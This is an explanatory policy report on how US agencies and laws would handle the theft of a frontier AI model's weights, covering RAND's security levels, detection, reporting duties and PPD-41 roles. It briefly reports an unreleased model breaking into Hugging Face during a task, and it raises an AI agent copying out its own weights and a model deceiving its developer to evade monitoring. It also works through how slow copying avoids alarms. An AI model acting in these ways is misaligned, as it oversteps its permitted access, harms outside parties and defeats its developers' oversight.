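# How the US Government Would Respond to the Theft of a Frontier AI Model's Weights

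## What does it mean to steal a model's weights, and has it happened?

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. The company that trains the model, called its developer, starts with numbers that produce gibberish, runs an enormous amount of text through a program that uses them, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the output is useful. These learned numbers are the model's weights. The weights and the program that runs them make up the working model. They are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone who copies the files has the model.

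The weights of a frontier model (one about as capable as the best in existence at the time) are awkward to guard because they are very expensive to make and a thief can copy them while leaving the developer's own copy intact. American legislators worry most about theft by China. If a leading American developer's weights were stolen, several federal agencies would have grounds to act. The FBI investigates intrusions, the Commerce Department runs export controls on sensitive technology, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency in the Department of Homeland Security, helps victims secure their systems. How much any of them could achieve depends a good deal on what a thief has after copying the files.

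### What the thief gets, and what is missing from the box

Someone who steals a model's weights mainly avoids the cost of training the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are now old, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, estimates that a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering.

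Running a trained model costs far less than training one. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief's costs would differ, but the gap is too wide for the difference to matter much.

The thief also escapes the developer's rules. The developer can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts when people use a model through its website or programming interface, but not when someone runs a stolen copy. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen what goes into the model and what comes out. ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that went through Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, points out that the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 runs behind broader filters, while Mythos 5 is open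 by invitation only. A thief who took the weights from a server running Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5 as well.

Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, but further training can undo this. According to *AI Security Priorities*, an adversary could remove the safeguards from stolen weights and distribute an unrestricted version widely.

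In an April 2026 letter to nine AI companies, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks compared stealing a model's weights to stealing a finished product, where an ordinary spy would get a blueprint (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The comparison is a good one, but the weights can't run on their own. A thief also needs serving software, which spreads the model over many chips and feeds it users' requests. That software has to suit the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, though RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief also needs the chips, and a lot of them if the model is to serve many people.

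A thief who has only the weights lacks the developer's research insights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that these insights, unlike weights, are spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and what the staff know, rather than stored in one digital object. Without them, a thief can use the model but will have a harder time building the next one. The developer will also go on to train better versions, and the stolen copy will include none of those improvements.

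How much these gaps matter depends on the thief. A criminal gang with no data centre would struggle to use the weights, but a state could give them to a domestic AI company that already has most of what is missing, including engineers and serving software.

### Theft, distillation, borrowed logins and leaks

People use the word "stolen" for at least four different events, and the government's options differ for each.

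Stealing a model's weights, in the strict sense, means copying the files out of a network without permission, which security specialists call exfiltration. The thief then has an exact copy of the model on machines that the developer does not control and cannot switch off.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The distiller sends the stronger model many questions and trains on the replies, without ever having access to the weights. The result is a different model with some of the original's abilities. Most of the accusations that American officials made against Chinese companies in 2026 were about distillation, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on it. RAND's report blurs the distinction slightly by counting distillation among the ways to attack a model's weights, because its scope includes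 "mimicry" as well as copying.

Unauthorised use is less serious than stealing the weights. Someone obtains a login or key and uses the model, but the weights stay on the servers. The access ends when somebody revokes the login or key.

Weights become public through a leak, in which an insider or a customer may post them, or through a release, in which the developer publishes them on purpose and the model becomes open-weight. Either way, the developer loses control of the weights at that point, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A theft can also become a leak if the thief publishes the weights, and there may then be thousands of holders to find instead of one.

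The best-known incident of 2026 was a case of unauthorised use, although much of the commentary treated it as something worse. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company offered it only to about 40 organisations, for defensive work. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting that a handful of people in a private Discord chat began using the model that same day. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was located, drawing on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The Next Web reported that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and that Anthropic said it had no evidence of the access reaching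 beyond the contractor's environment.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes what appears to be the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which summarizes the report, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key and used models outside their assigned work. They could access Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, which fits the interval between the announcement on April 7 and Bloomberg's story on April 21. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights.

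The word "leaked" in Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline is therefore wrong. The Mythos weights never left the developer's control, so the access could be ended in ninety minutes. The same article quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who reasoned that if a random Discord group had got in, China must already have done so. That may be true, but it is a guess about a different event, and the use of borrowed credentials is not evidence for or against it. In a May 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), 35 House members more carefully called the incident "not model-weight theft". They took it as a sign that restricted models become targets soon after people learn what they can do, and asked the White House to plan separately for stolen weights, unauthorised access and successful distillation.

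### The ways in, and RAND's five levels

RAND catalogued 38 methods that could help an attacker reach the weights, and attackers have used the vast majority of them against various real systems. Broadly, an attacker can break in from outside, work through an insider, or go through a supplier.

Attackers do not always need sophisticated methods. RAND's examples include the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in a media program on one employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. More expensive attacks use "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, which states collect and reuse across operations.

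Insiders may act out of greed or grievance, or under threat, and a foreign intelligence service can also try to get its own candidate hired. The 32 experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders are a serious risk but disagreed about the remedy. Some thought weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Grassley and Banks asked each of the nine companies how many people it authorises to access its weights. They also asked what the company would tell the government if the insider were the model itself, an AI agent trying to copy out weights.

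The supplier route exists because weights are kept in more than one place. Developers may run their models in other companies' data centres, and some customers run a model on their own premises. Equipment makers and software vendors have some access too. The Mythos users got in through a vendor, helped by information taken from another firm.

Blocking one of these routes leaves the others open. Even if one server is perfectly defended, an attacker could steal a less secure copy of the weights. RAND therefore grouped security measures into levels and defined each level by the kind of attacker it should stop.

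| Level | The attacker it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every door at random | Multifactor login, access logs, a commercial cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Encrypted weights on servers only, with monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; an insider-threat programme |
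| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits in hardware on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

A system at SL1 through SL4 can "likely" thwart its attacker, but one could only "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system thwarts most of its attackers. RAND's experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others that no system would much hinder a top state operation.

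In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not be achieved with what was then available. In August 2025 Nevo, who had led the RAND study, published *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposed a national effort to reach it. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted with frontier developers and government partners, followed in May 2026. It concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as building facilities and buying hardware. Since the industry is still working out the requirements, presumably no developer has reached SL5 yet.

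Anthropic announced a stricter security standard for its model Claude Opus 4 in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers that this standard was meant to withstand. The list includes hacktivists, organised crime, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, but it includes state programmes only if they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". This is roughly RAND's SL3. The list excludes intelligence services that design an operation specifically against Anthropic, and the company wrote that it expected to need a higher standard against such attackers.

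Security goals had risen by 2026. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's revised policy gives more weight to insider threats and names RAND's SL4 in its recommendation for the whole industry. However, ai.rud.is noted that the August 2026 risk report acknowledges that after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

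Comparing developers is harder. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) found that the companies which publish security frameworks follow different standards and set different thresholds for tightening security, while other companies disclose less. All of these commitments are voluntary, and actual practice may be looser. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions weights that are still kept on researchers' own machines and laptops, which RAND's scheme forbids from SL2 upwards.

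### Has anyone done it?

RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its day leaked and could not be recovered. Meta's language model leaked online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4. Both cases are old, and neither involved a foreign intelligence service secretly keeping the weights for itself.

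Espionage against AI companies has also happened. Early in 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee, a Chinese national, of stealing proprietary information about the company's AI development. Grassley and Banks cite the case in their letter as proof that the threat is real, but they do not say that the stolen information included a model's weights. The case is good evidence that insiders can take valuable material out of a leading AI company.

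There is little public evidence of weight theft in the strict sense. The most direct request for more came from Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. In autumn 2026 he wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, asking for all their data on known attempts by hostile actors to obtain model weights and for a detailed account of their current defences. Khanna argued that a theft could wipe out the American lead in an instant, and that national security had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few firms. This account of the letter comes from *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), published on October 1 by the Chinese financial news site 中财网, which reported no replies. The article says that direct theft of complete weights remains comparatively rare, but it neither names a case nor says that none has occurred.

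Grassley and Banks had already asked the companies in April whether they believed they could robustly secure their weights against Chinese attackers, and had requested answers by May 26. Outsiders would learn more from frank replies to the two letters than from all the press coverage so far.

The lack of a confirmed case in these sources is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a company can report only the thefts it notices. RAND observed that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. A state that stole weights would also keep quiet about it, because the copy loses much of its value once the owner starts looking for it. None of this is evidence that a theft has taken place, but a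 successful theft could look much the same from outside as no theft at all, possibly for a long time.

### A worked example

Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into an American developer's network and copies the weights of its best model, and the developer finds out three weeks later. The model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Each takes up two bytes, so the weights total 2 terabytes.

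The case is invented. The size is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models took up terabytes and expected them to grow.

Copying two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, takes about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is common in data centres, and about 44 hours over a decent home connection of 100 megabits a second. Both figures assume that the thief has the whole connection and nothing interrupts the transfer. A thief who accepted a small loss of quality could halve the time by first rounding each weight to a single byte.

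A thief may prefer to copy the weights slowly, because a sudden surge of outgoing data can set off alarms. Spread evenly over three weeks, the same copy needs less than 9 megabits a second. RAND's SL4 therefore calls for a physical cap on the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A cap of half a megabit a second would stretch the copy to about a year. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence with little disruption to legitimate work. Others said they would fail to stop thieves and would badly hamper customers, whose answers have to leave the same machines.

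In the example, there is no cap and the thief uses the fast connection, so the transfer takes 27 minutes. The intelligence service has had the complete model for nearly three weeks when the developer's security team first notices that something is wrong.

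## How would the theft be discovered, and must the developer report it?

After the foreign intelligence service in the example copies the two terabytes of weights, the originals are still in place, the model keeps serving customers, and no one demands a ransom. The theft leaves behind a record that an account opened the files, a record of data leaving the network, and perhaps some of the intruder's tools. The developer will learn of the theft only if its staff interpret this evidence correctly or someone outside the company tells them.

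### How a theft comes to light

Only the developer's own alarms could detect the theft in time to interrupt the copying. Some monitor access to the weights and go off when, for example, an engineer's account opens files the engineer has never needed before. Others monitor how much data leaves the network. Both produce false alarms because developers routinely move weights around. Every new data centre that serves the model needs a full copy, and sending one can look much like a theft on a traffic graph.

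How much the thief gets depends on how quickly someone responds to the alarm. If someone cuts the connection after 20 of the 27 minutes, the thief has about three-quarters of the file, and a model missing a quarter of its numbers probably won't work without expensive repair. The thief will have the whole file if nobody reads the alarm until the next morning.

Leading developers do not always notice what their own systems are doing to the outside world. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, trying to complete a task, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI took several more days to realise that its own model was responsible. Senator Banks described the episode in an August letter to the Treasury Secretary, which his office published as *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). The episode is an imperfect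 guide to weight theft, because other alarms might have caught a spy copying files.

Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that companies hire after break-ins, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that 57% of the victims in its 2024 cases first heard of the intrusion from someone else. Across all cases, the intruders went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. The median was 10 days when the victim found the intruder, 26 when an outsider raised the alarm, and 5 when the attacker did so, usually to demand a ransom.

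Spies stay in networks longer than extortionists do. In September 2025 Google described a campaign by suspected Chinese hackers against American technology companies and law firms, among others, in which the intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. All these figures exclude undiscovered intrusions, so the real averages are presumably longer. The three weeks in the example are optimistic for a state operation.

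An American intelligence agency might discover the theft by seeing the weights, or hearing people discuss them, inside a foreign network. Its tip could be the only warning the developer gets. The agency will want to protect its source, so the tip may be vague, and the developer may learn only an internet address and a date to look up in its logs.

A colleague may also report an insider. Such reports are most likely to catch a thief who has to do something visible, such as asking for access their job doesn't require, and least likely to catch one whose job already includes handling the weights.

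Finally, the theft may be discovered when the model turns up elsewhere. If the thief publishes the files, the developer can compare them with its own and confirm the match within hours. If the thief only offers answers from the model, the developer has the harder task of recognising the model from its outputs. If an intelligence service uses the model only on its own premises, outsiders have neither files nor outputs to examine.

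### The developer's first days

Suppose that in the example, a security engineer notices on day 21 that an automated account read every weight file three weeks earlier. The company first has to find out what data left its network, so it compares the access log with its records of outgoing traffic, if it still has them. It also checks whether the files were encrypted and whether the intruder reached the key, because encrypted weights are useless without it. Investigators will want to know whether the intruder also took the serving software and research notes.

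The company also wants to remove the intruder, but acting too quickly can ruin the investigation. Switching off a machine erases its working memory, which may hold the only copy of the intruder's tools, so investigators copy the memory and disks first. Closing one entry point at a time is also risky, because an intruder who notices can retreat to another and wait, so responders usually prefer to find all the entry points and close them together.

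That takes time, and the intruder may come back for the next model in the meantime. A sensible compromise would be to immediately disconnect the machines holding other valuable weights and give the investigators a day or two with the rest of the network.

After that, the company replaces its passwords, access tokens and encryption keys. This protects the copies still on its servers but not the stolen one. Then it searches the network again, since an intruder with three weeks could have created accounts that look like ordinary ones. Until the search is over, staff should discuss the incident by phone or on separate equipment, in case the intruder is reading their email.

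The developer should call the FBI and CISA without waiting for all this. The FBI may recognise the intruder's methods from another case, and CISA can warn other likely targets. According to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, the reporting form that CISA revised in November 2026 includes a question about whether an incident involved malware, hacking, trickery or an insider. On the first day, the developer might not know even this, but it could report that it doesn't know yet.

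Cloud companies that host the model need an early warning because the intruder may have come through their systems or may still be in them. Other developers need one because they may use the same supplier or the same flawed software. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act encourages such warnings by protecting companies from lawsuits over the technical details they share. But in November, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reported that the act was due to expire in December 2026 and that three dozen business groups were pressing Congress to renew it for ten years.

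### What the law requires

A developer generally does not have to tell the government that its best model has been stolen. Four sets of rules come closest to requiring a report.

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | How fast | What triggers the duty | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Theft of weights, once it causes death or injury | No report due |
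| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | Developers above the same threshold, to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | The same as in California | No report due |
| The federal CIRCIA rule, as proposed in 2024 | Most larger companies in 16 critical sectors and some smaller ones, to CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief | A substantial cyber incident | Report due if the final rule keeps these terms, but only once it takes effect |
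| The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) disclosure rule | Companies with publicly traded shares, to the public | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | An incident that matters to investors | Depends on whether the developer is listed |

#### California and New York

Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights is not enough on its own to require a report. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the definition covers exfiltration of a model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* traces this condition to late amendments to the bill, so it was probably deliberate.

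The law also has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But this deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident", and a theft that has so far hurt nobody isn't one. In the example, the developer could learn that a hostile state had its best model and still not have to report the theft to California.

The definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes a model's part in more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through a few listed routes such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The developer's "storage" of the model can count as contributing to the harm. So if the thief let the stolen model act on its own and it wrecked a bank's systems, the developer might well have to report, but only after the damage was done.

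A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, outside a test, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In this case, the law does not require any injury. A model that tricked its developer and copied out its own weights could therefore be reportable at once, while a foreign agent's theft of the same weights would not be.

Both state laws also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps), and a model's size alone does not determine whether it qualifies. A common rule of thumb estimates that training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. If the example's model uses all of its trillion parameters for every token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this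 one used a tenth, the estimate would be 1.2 × 10^25, well under the threshold, though later training also counts towards the total.

A very capable model could therefore fall outside both laws. Read literally, they would not require its developer to report the theft even if somebody died. California encourages reports about models below the threshold but does not require them. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition.

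New York's amended act repeats California's definition of an incident almost word for word, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate, but gives the developer less time to report. The developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger is a good idea because it prevents a company from delaying the deadline by putting off its conclusion. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

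New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it could miss an unreleased model that exists only in California and a data centre in Texas. The governor signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI counts the exfiltration of weights as a serious incident. Companies that signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have five days to report such an incident to the European Commission's AI Office. An American developer that signed could therefore have a clearer duty to report a theft to the EU than to the US government.

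#### The federal rule that is not yet a rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left CISA to decide which organisations it covers. CISA's proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), does not name AI developers, but it would probably cover them in two ways.

It covers any organisation that is too big to count as a small business and operates in one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which include information technology. It also covers companies of any size that knowingly provide the federal government with software or computing services. A leading developer that sells its model to federal agencies would struggle to argue that it meets neither test.

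The theft would very likely count as an incident too. The proposed definition of a substantial cyber incident, as set out by the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), includes a "substantial loss of confidentiality", and the theft of a frontier model's weights is probably among the most substantial an AI company could suffer. The definition also includes unauthorised access through a cloud provider or another supplier. An incident can qualify without causing deaths, and the stolen files don't have to be critical infrastructure themselves, as Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) point out in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*.

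Under the proposal, the developer in the example would have to tell CISA by day 24 what it knew about which systems the intruder reached, when the intrusion began and how long it went unnoticed. The developer would then have to send updates until it had dealt with the incident.

But the rule is not yet binding. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing it and did not send a final version to the White House until October 1, 2026. According to Mascellino, that version was still under review on November 10. Fein and colleagues write that such a review can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until the end of December.

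The text is not public, and Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) says it is unclear how much CISA changed. At the agency's public meetings in June, many participants wanted the size test removed. If CISA removed it, a developer's duty to report might depend on whether the developer sells to the government.

For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, although the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, has called for incident reports. Some defence contractors must report intrusions to the Pentagon, but that duty concerns defence information and critical support to the military, so it would not normally cover the theft of a commercial model's weights.

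#### Telling the shareholders

Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, a developer with publicly traded shares must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The developer must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident.

The theft of a model is surely material to a company whose main asset is that model. It is less clear whether it would be material to Google or Microsoft, whose models are part of a much larger business. A privately held developer does not have to make such a filing.

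The filing is public, so the thief can read it. The company may leave out technical details that would hamper its response, but even a short notice would alert an intelligence service that its operation has been discovered. The Attorney General can delay disclosure for up to 30 days if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can then extend the delay by up to 30 days and, in extraordinary national security cases, by a final 60. Delays beyond 120 days require an SEC order.

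In the example, delaying disclosure might make sense if investigators were watching the intruder or other developers still had the same flaw. Companies send requests for a delay through the FBI, so a listed developer that wants one has to tell the FBI about the theft. The disclosure rule is meant to protect investors, but it may be the most dependable way for the government to learn of a theft under current law.

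### What the companies promise, and what two senators asked

Developers could promise more than the law requires. SB 53 requires those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. Because a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to injury, a developer could meet the legal minimum without stating whom it would contact about a theft that injured no one.

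The existing promises are general. In the 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform the authorities if a model reached one of the framework's danger thresholds and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately about an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event. A theft could meet either test, but the company would decide whether it did.

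A more specific promise would be legally enforceable. California requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, and New York will fine one that doesn't. If a company promised in its framework to call the FBI within a day of suspecting a theft, either state could hold it to that. This also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

In April 2026 letters published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, Senators Grassley and Banks asked nine companies for their policies on notifying the government if the company "detects, suspects, or reasonably assesses" that a foreign-linked actor had accessed or copied its weights. They asked any company without a policy to say so and explain why. This threshold is lower than that in any of the American rules, because suspicion is enough and no injury or finding of materiality is required.

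The letters are requests, not subpoenas, so the companies could answer in private or not at all. Banks follows the subject closely, yet he was still looking for an answer two weeks later, when he asked five senior officials how companies should notify the government if China stole an advanced model's weights. In that letter, which his office published as *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), he also asked what would happen if a company withheld national security information "for financial or political reasons".

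### Why a company might wait

The most common reason for delay is that the company isn't sure what happened. In the first days it may have only one odd log entry, with several innocent explanations. Its lawyers will not want a guess in writing, especially one that customers or shareholders could later use in court. Rules that count the reporting deadline from when a company reaches a conclusion add to the delay, because they give the company a reason to reach it slowly.

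Developers would also have a financial reason not to disclose the theft. A publicly traded developer would expect its share price to fall, and a private one might be raising billions of dollars from investors who are paying for the very model that was stolen.

A developer may also worry that officials who learn a hostile state has a leading model will want a say in how the company guards its next one, whom it employs and when it may release anything. Grassley and Banks had already asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employs and how many of them have access to the weights. An executive might reasonably expect the government to issue orders on these matters after a theft.

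Legal protection can remove some of these worries, though it can't control what investors think of the company. CISA can already shield voluntary reports from public disclosure. According to Fein and colleagues, CIRCIA goes further by exempting reports from freedom-of-information requests, preserving lawyer–client privilege and stopping regulators from using a report's contents against the company. The law firm Cooley's *CISA opens notice and comment process on CIRCIA draft regulations* explains that, under the proposed rule, this last protection covers only information that a regulator obtained "solely" through the report, so a company that must also report to the SEC or a state regulator may not benefit.

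Companies' objections to early reporting deserve an answer. Some participants in CISA's meetings warned that broad duties would bury the agency in trivial reports. Others feared that the reports would put details of many companies' weaknesses in one place, where hackers could find them.

The first objection is weak for stolen weights, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and they presumably seldom suspect a theft. The second is stronger, since such a file would be valuable to a spy, but it is mainly an argument for keeping first reports short. A phone call saying that someone may have copied the weights, and giving the intruder's known internet addresses, would be enough for the FBI to start investigating.

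The benefit of an early call is less certain. By day 21 of the example, the copy has been abroad for three weeks, and another two days will hardly improve the thief's position. But the same intruder may be inside a second developer's network, where the weights could still be protected, and the rented servers that carried the data may hold evidence the thief has not yet wiped. A protected duty to report a suspected theft within a day or so therefore seems well worth having, but the American rules in force in December 2026 do not contain one.

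## Which federal agency would be in charge?

The developer in the example calls the FBI on day 21, but no single office runs the whole federal response. Under a directive that President Obama signed in 2016, the FBI would lead the investigation, CISA would lead the effort to help the developer, and the Director of National Intelligence would bring together what the intelligence agencies know. The directive assigns no one to decide what to do about the copy abroad. In 2026 President Trump gave several other agencies a part in AI security and set up a task force above them, but as far as is publicly known, that decision is still not assigned to anyone.

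### Three leads for one break-in

The White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), or PPD-41, divides the federal response to a cyber incident into three jobs that run at the same time.

Threat response means pursuing the intruder. The FBI leads it, together with a joint task force of investigators from several agencies. Agents collect evidence at the victim's site, try to identify the intruder, and look for other victims and ways to disrupt the attacker. The directive gives the FBI this job because serious incidents often involve at least the possibility that a foreign state is responsible.

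Asset response means helping the victim. PPD-41 assigns it to the Department of Homeland Security, where CISA now does the work. CISA would offer the developer technical help and check whether other organisations have the same weakness.

The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies, is responsible for intelligence support. Analysts at the Director's small centre for cyber threats would combine reports from different agencies and identify what is still unknown.

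The government handles most incidents through ordinary channels. PPD-41 adds procedures for a "significant cyber incident", defined as one likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations, the economy, or the public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. Unlike California's reporting law, the directive can apply even if no one has been hurt.

Two bodies coordinate the response to a significant incident. One is the Cyber Response Group, a standing White House committee that deals with policy. According to the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), its usual members include senior officials from the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, and from the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects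 military networks.

The other body, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, exists for one incident only. It normally consists of the three lead agencies and any others the case requires, and it can include the victim company or foreign partners. The Cyber Response Group or a more senior White House committee can order one, and any two agencies that regularly attend the Cyber Response Group can request one.

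A coordination group must also form when an incident affects infrastructure whose failure, in the judgement of the Secretary of Homeland Security, could be catastrophic for a region or the country. Executive Order 13636, which created a list of such infrastructure in 2013, barred the Secretary from adding commercial information technology products or consumer services, so an AI developer might not be listed. This probably matters little for stolen weights, because officials can form a group in other ways.

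The coordination group has no powers of its own. Each agency keeps its legal authority and control of its people and equipment, so the group can do only what its members agree to do.

### Is the 2016 plan still in force?

PPD-41 still appears to be in force. A presidential directive normally stays in force until a later president revokes or replaces it, and none seems to have done so publicly. Trump's first administration used the directive's arrangements in December 2020, after hackers broke into federal agencies' networks through software made by SolarWinds. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed a coordination group within days of the breach's discovery.

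In June 2026, Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, published an agency-by-agency guide titled *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* The guide still lists the FBI as the lead agency for investigating cyber intrusions. None of this is proof, since a president can change such a directive without publishing the change.

The Department of Homeland Security first published the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which turns the directive into working procedures, in 2016. In a fact sheet, CISA (2023) promised an updated plan by the end of 2024. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), released that December, was only a draft for public comment, marked on its cover as not representing the government's final position. Comments closed on February 14, 2025, and CISA's website still presented the update as a draft that August.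 No final version seems to have followed.

Responders to a theft in December 2026 would therefore be working from a plan that is ten years old and predates both CISA and ChatGPT. The plan's age might not matter much in the first week, because investigators at an AI company would look for the same things as investigators at a bank, such as how the intruder got in and which machines received the data. It would matter more after they had finished, if the stolen model was still running somewhere.

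### The example under the 2016 directive

The developer loses little by calling one agency before the others, because PPD-41 requires whichever agency first learns of an incident to notify the others rapidly. If the developer calls its local FBI office on the afternoon of day 21, CISA and the intelligence agencies should soon know as well.

The theft would almost certainly count as significant, because a foreign intelligence service would have one of the country's most capable models. Officials might hesitate for a day or two if the logs did not show whether the weights had left the network. Once they were satisfied that the theft was significant, the FBI and CISA could request a coordination group without waiting for the White House.

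The FBI and CISA might disagree about how soon to shut the intruder out. FBI agents may want to leave one entry point open and watch who uses it, while CISA's staff may want to close it before the intruder returns for the next model. PPD-41 requires responders to balance the investigation and national security against a quick return to normal, but it does not rank these goals. The developer controls its own network, so it would usually make the final decision.

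The developer would also keep control of its business decisions. When the victim is a private company, the government typically stays out of matters such as customer relations, legal liability and press statements. In the example, the developer would decide whether to tell its customers that a hostile state had a copy of the model they were using.

Federal responders also "generally will defer" to the victim about notifying other affected companies and the public. This rule suits stolen weights badly, though it is reasonable when a shop loses its customers' card numbers. Other AI developers may need a warning at once, and the victim has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The FBI and CISA would have grounds to make an exception, because their duties include finding other victims and organisations at risk.

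Different agencies would lead the response if the thief copied the weights from a government network. Under the White House annex, the Secretary of Defense manages both the investigation and the repair work for incidents on the Pentagon's network, and the Director of National Intelligence does the same for the intelligence agencies' networks. The FBI and CISA would only support them. Such a theft has become more plausible because Trump has told the national security agencies to adopt the newest models faster and to start exchanging models with one another. A developer's weights could be stolen from a classified network that its own staff were not allowed to inspect.

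### Who decides about the copy abroad?

PPD-41 works best for incidents that end. The victim repairs its systems, and the coordination group dissolves once a single agency can manage what is left. The chair of the Cyber Response Group then orders a review, due within 30 days.

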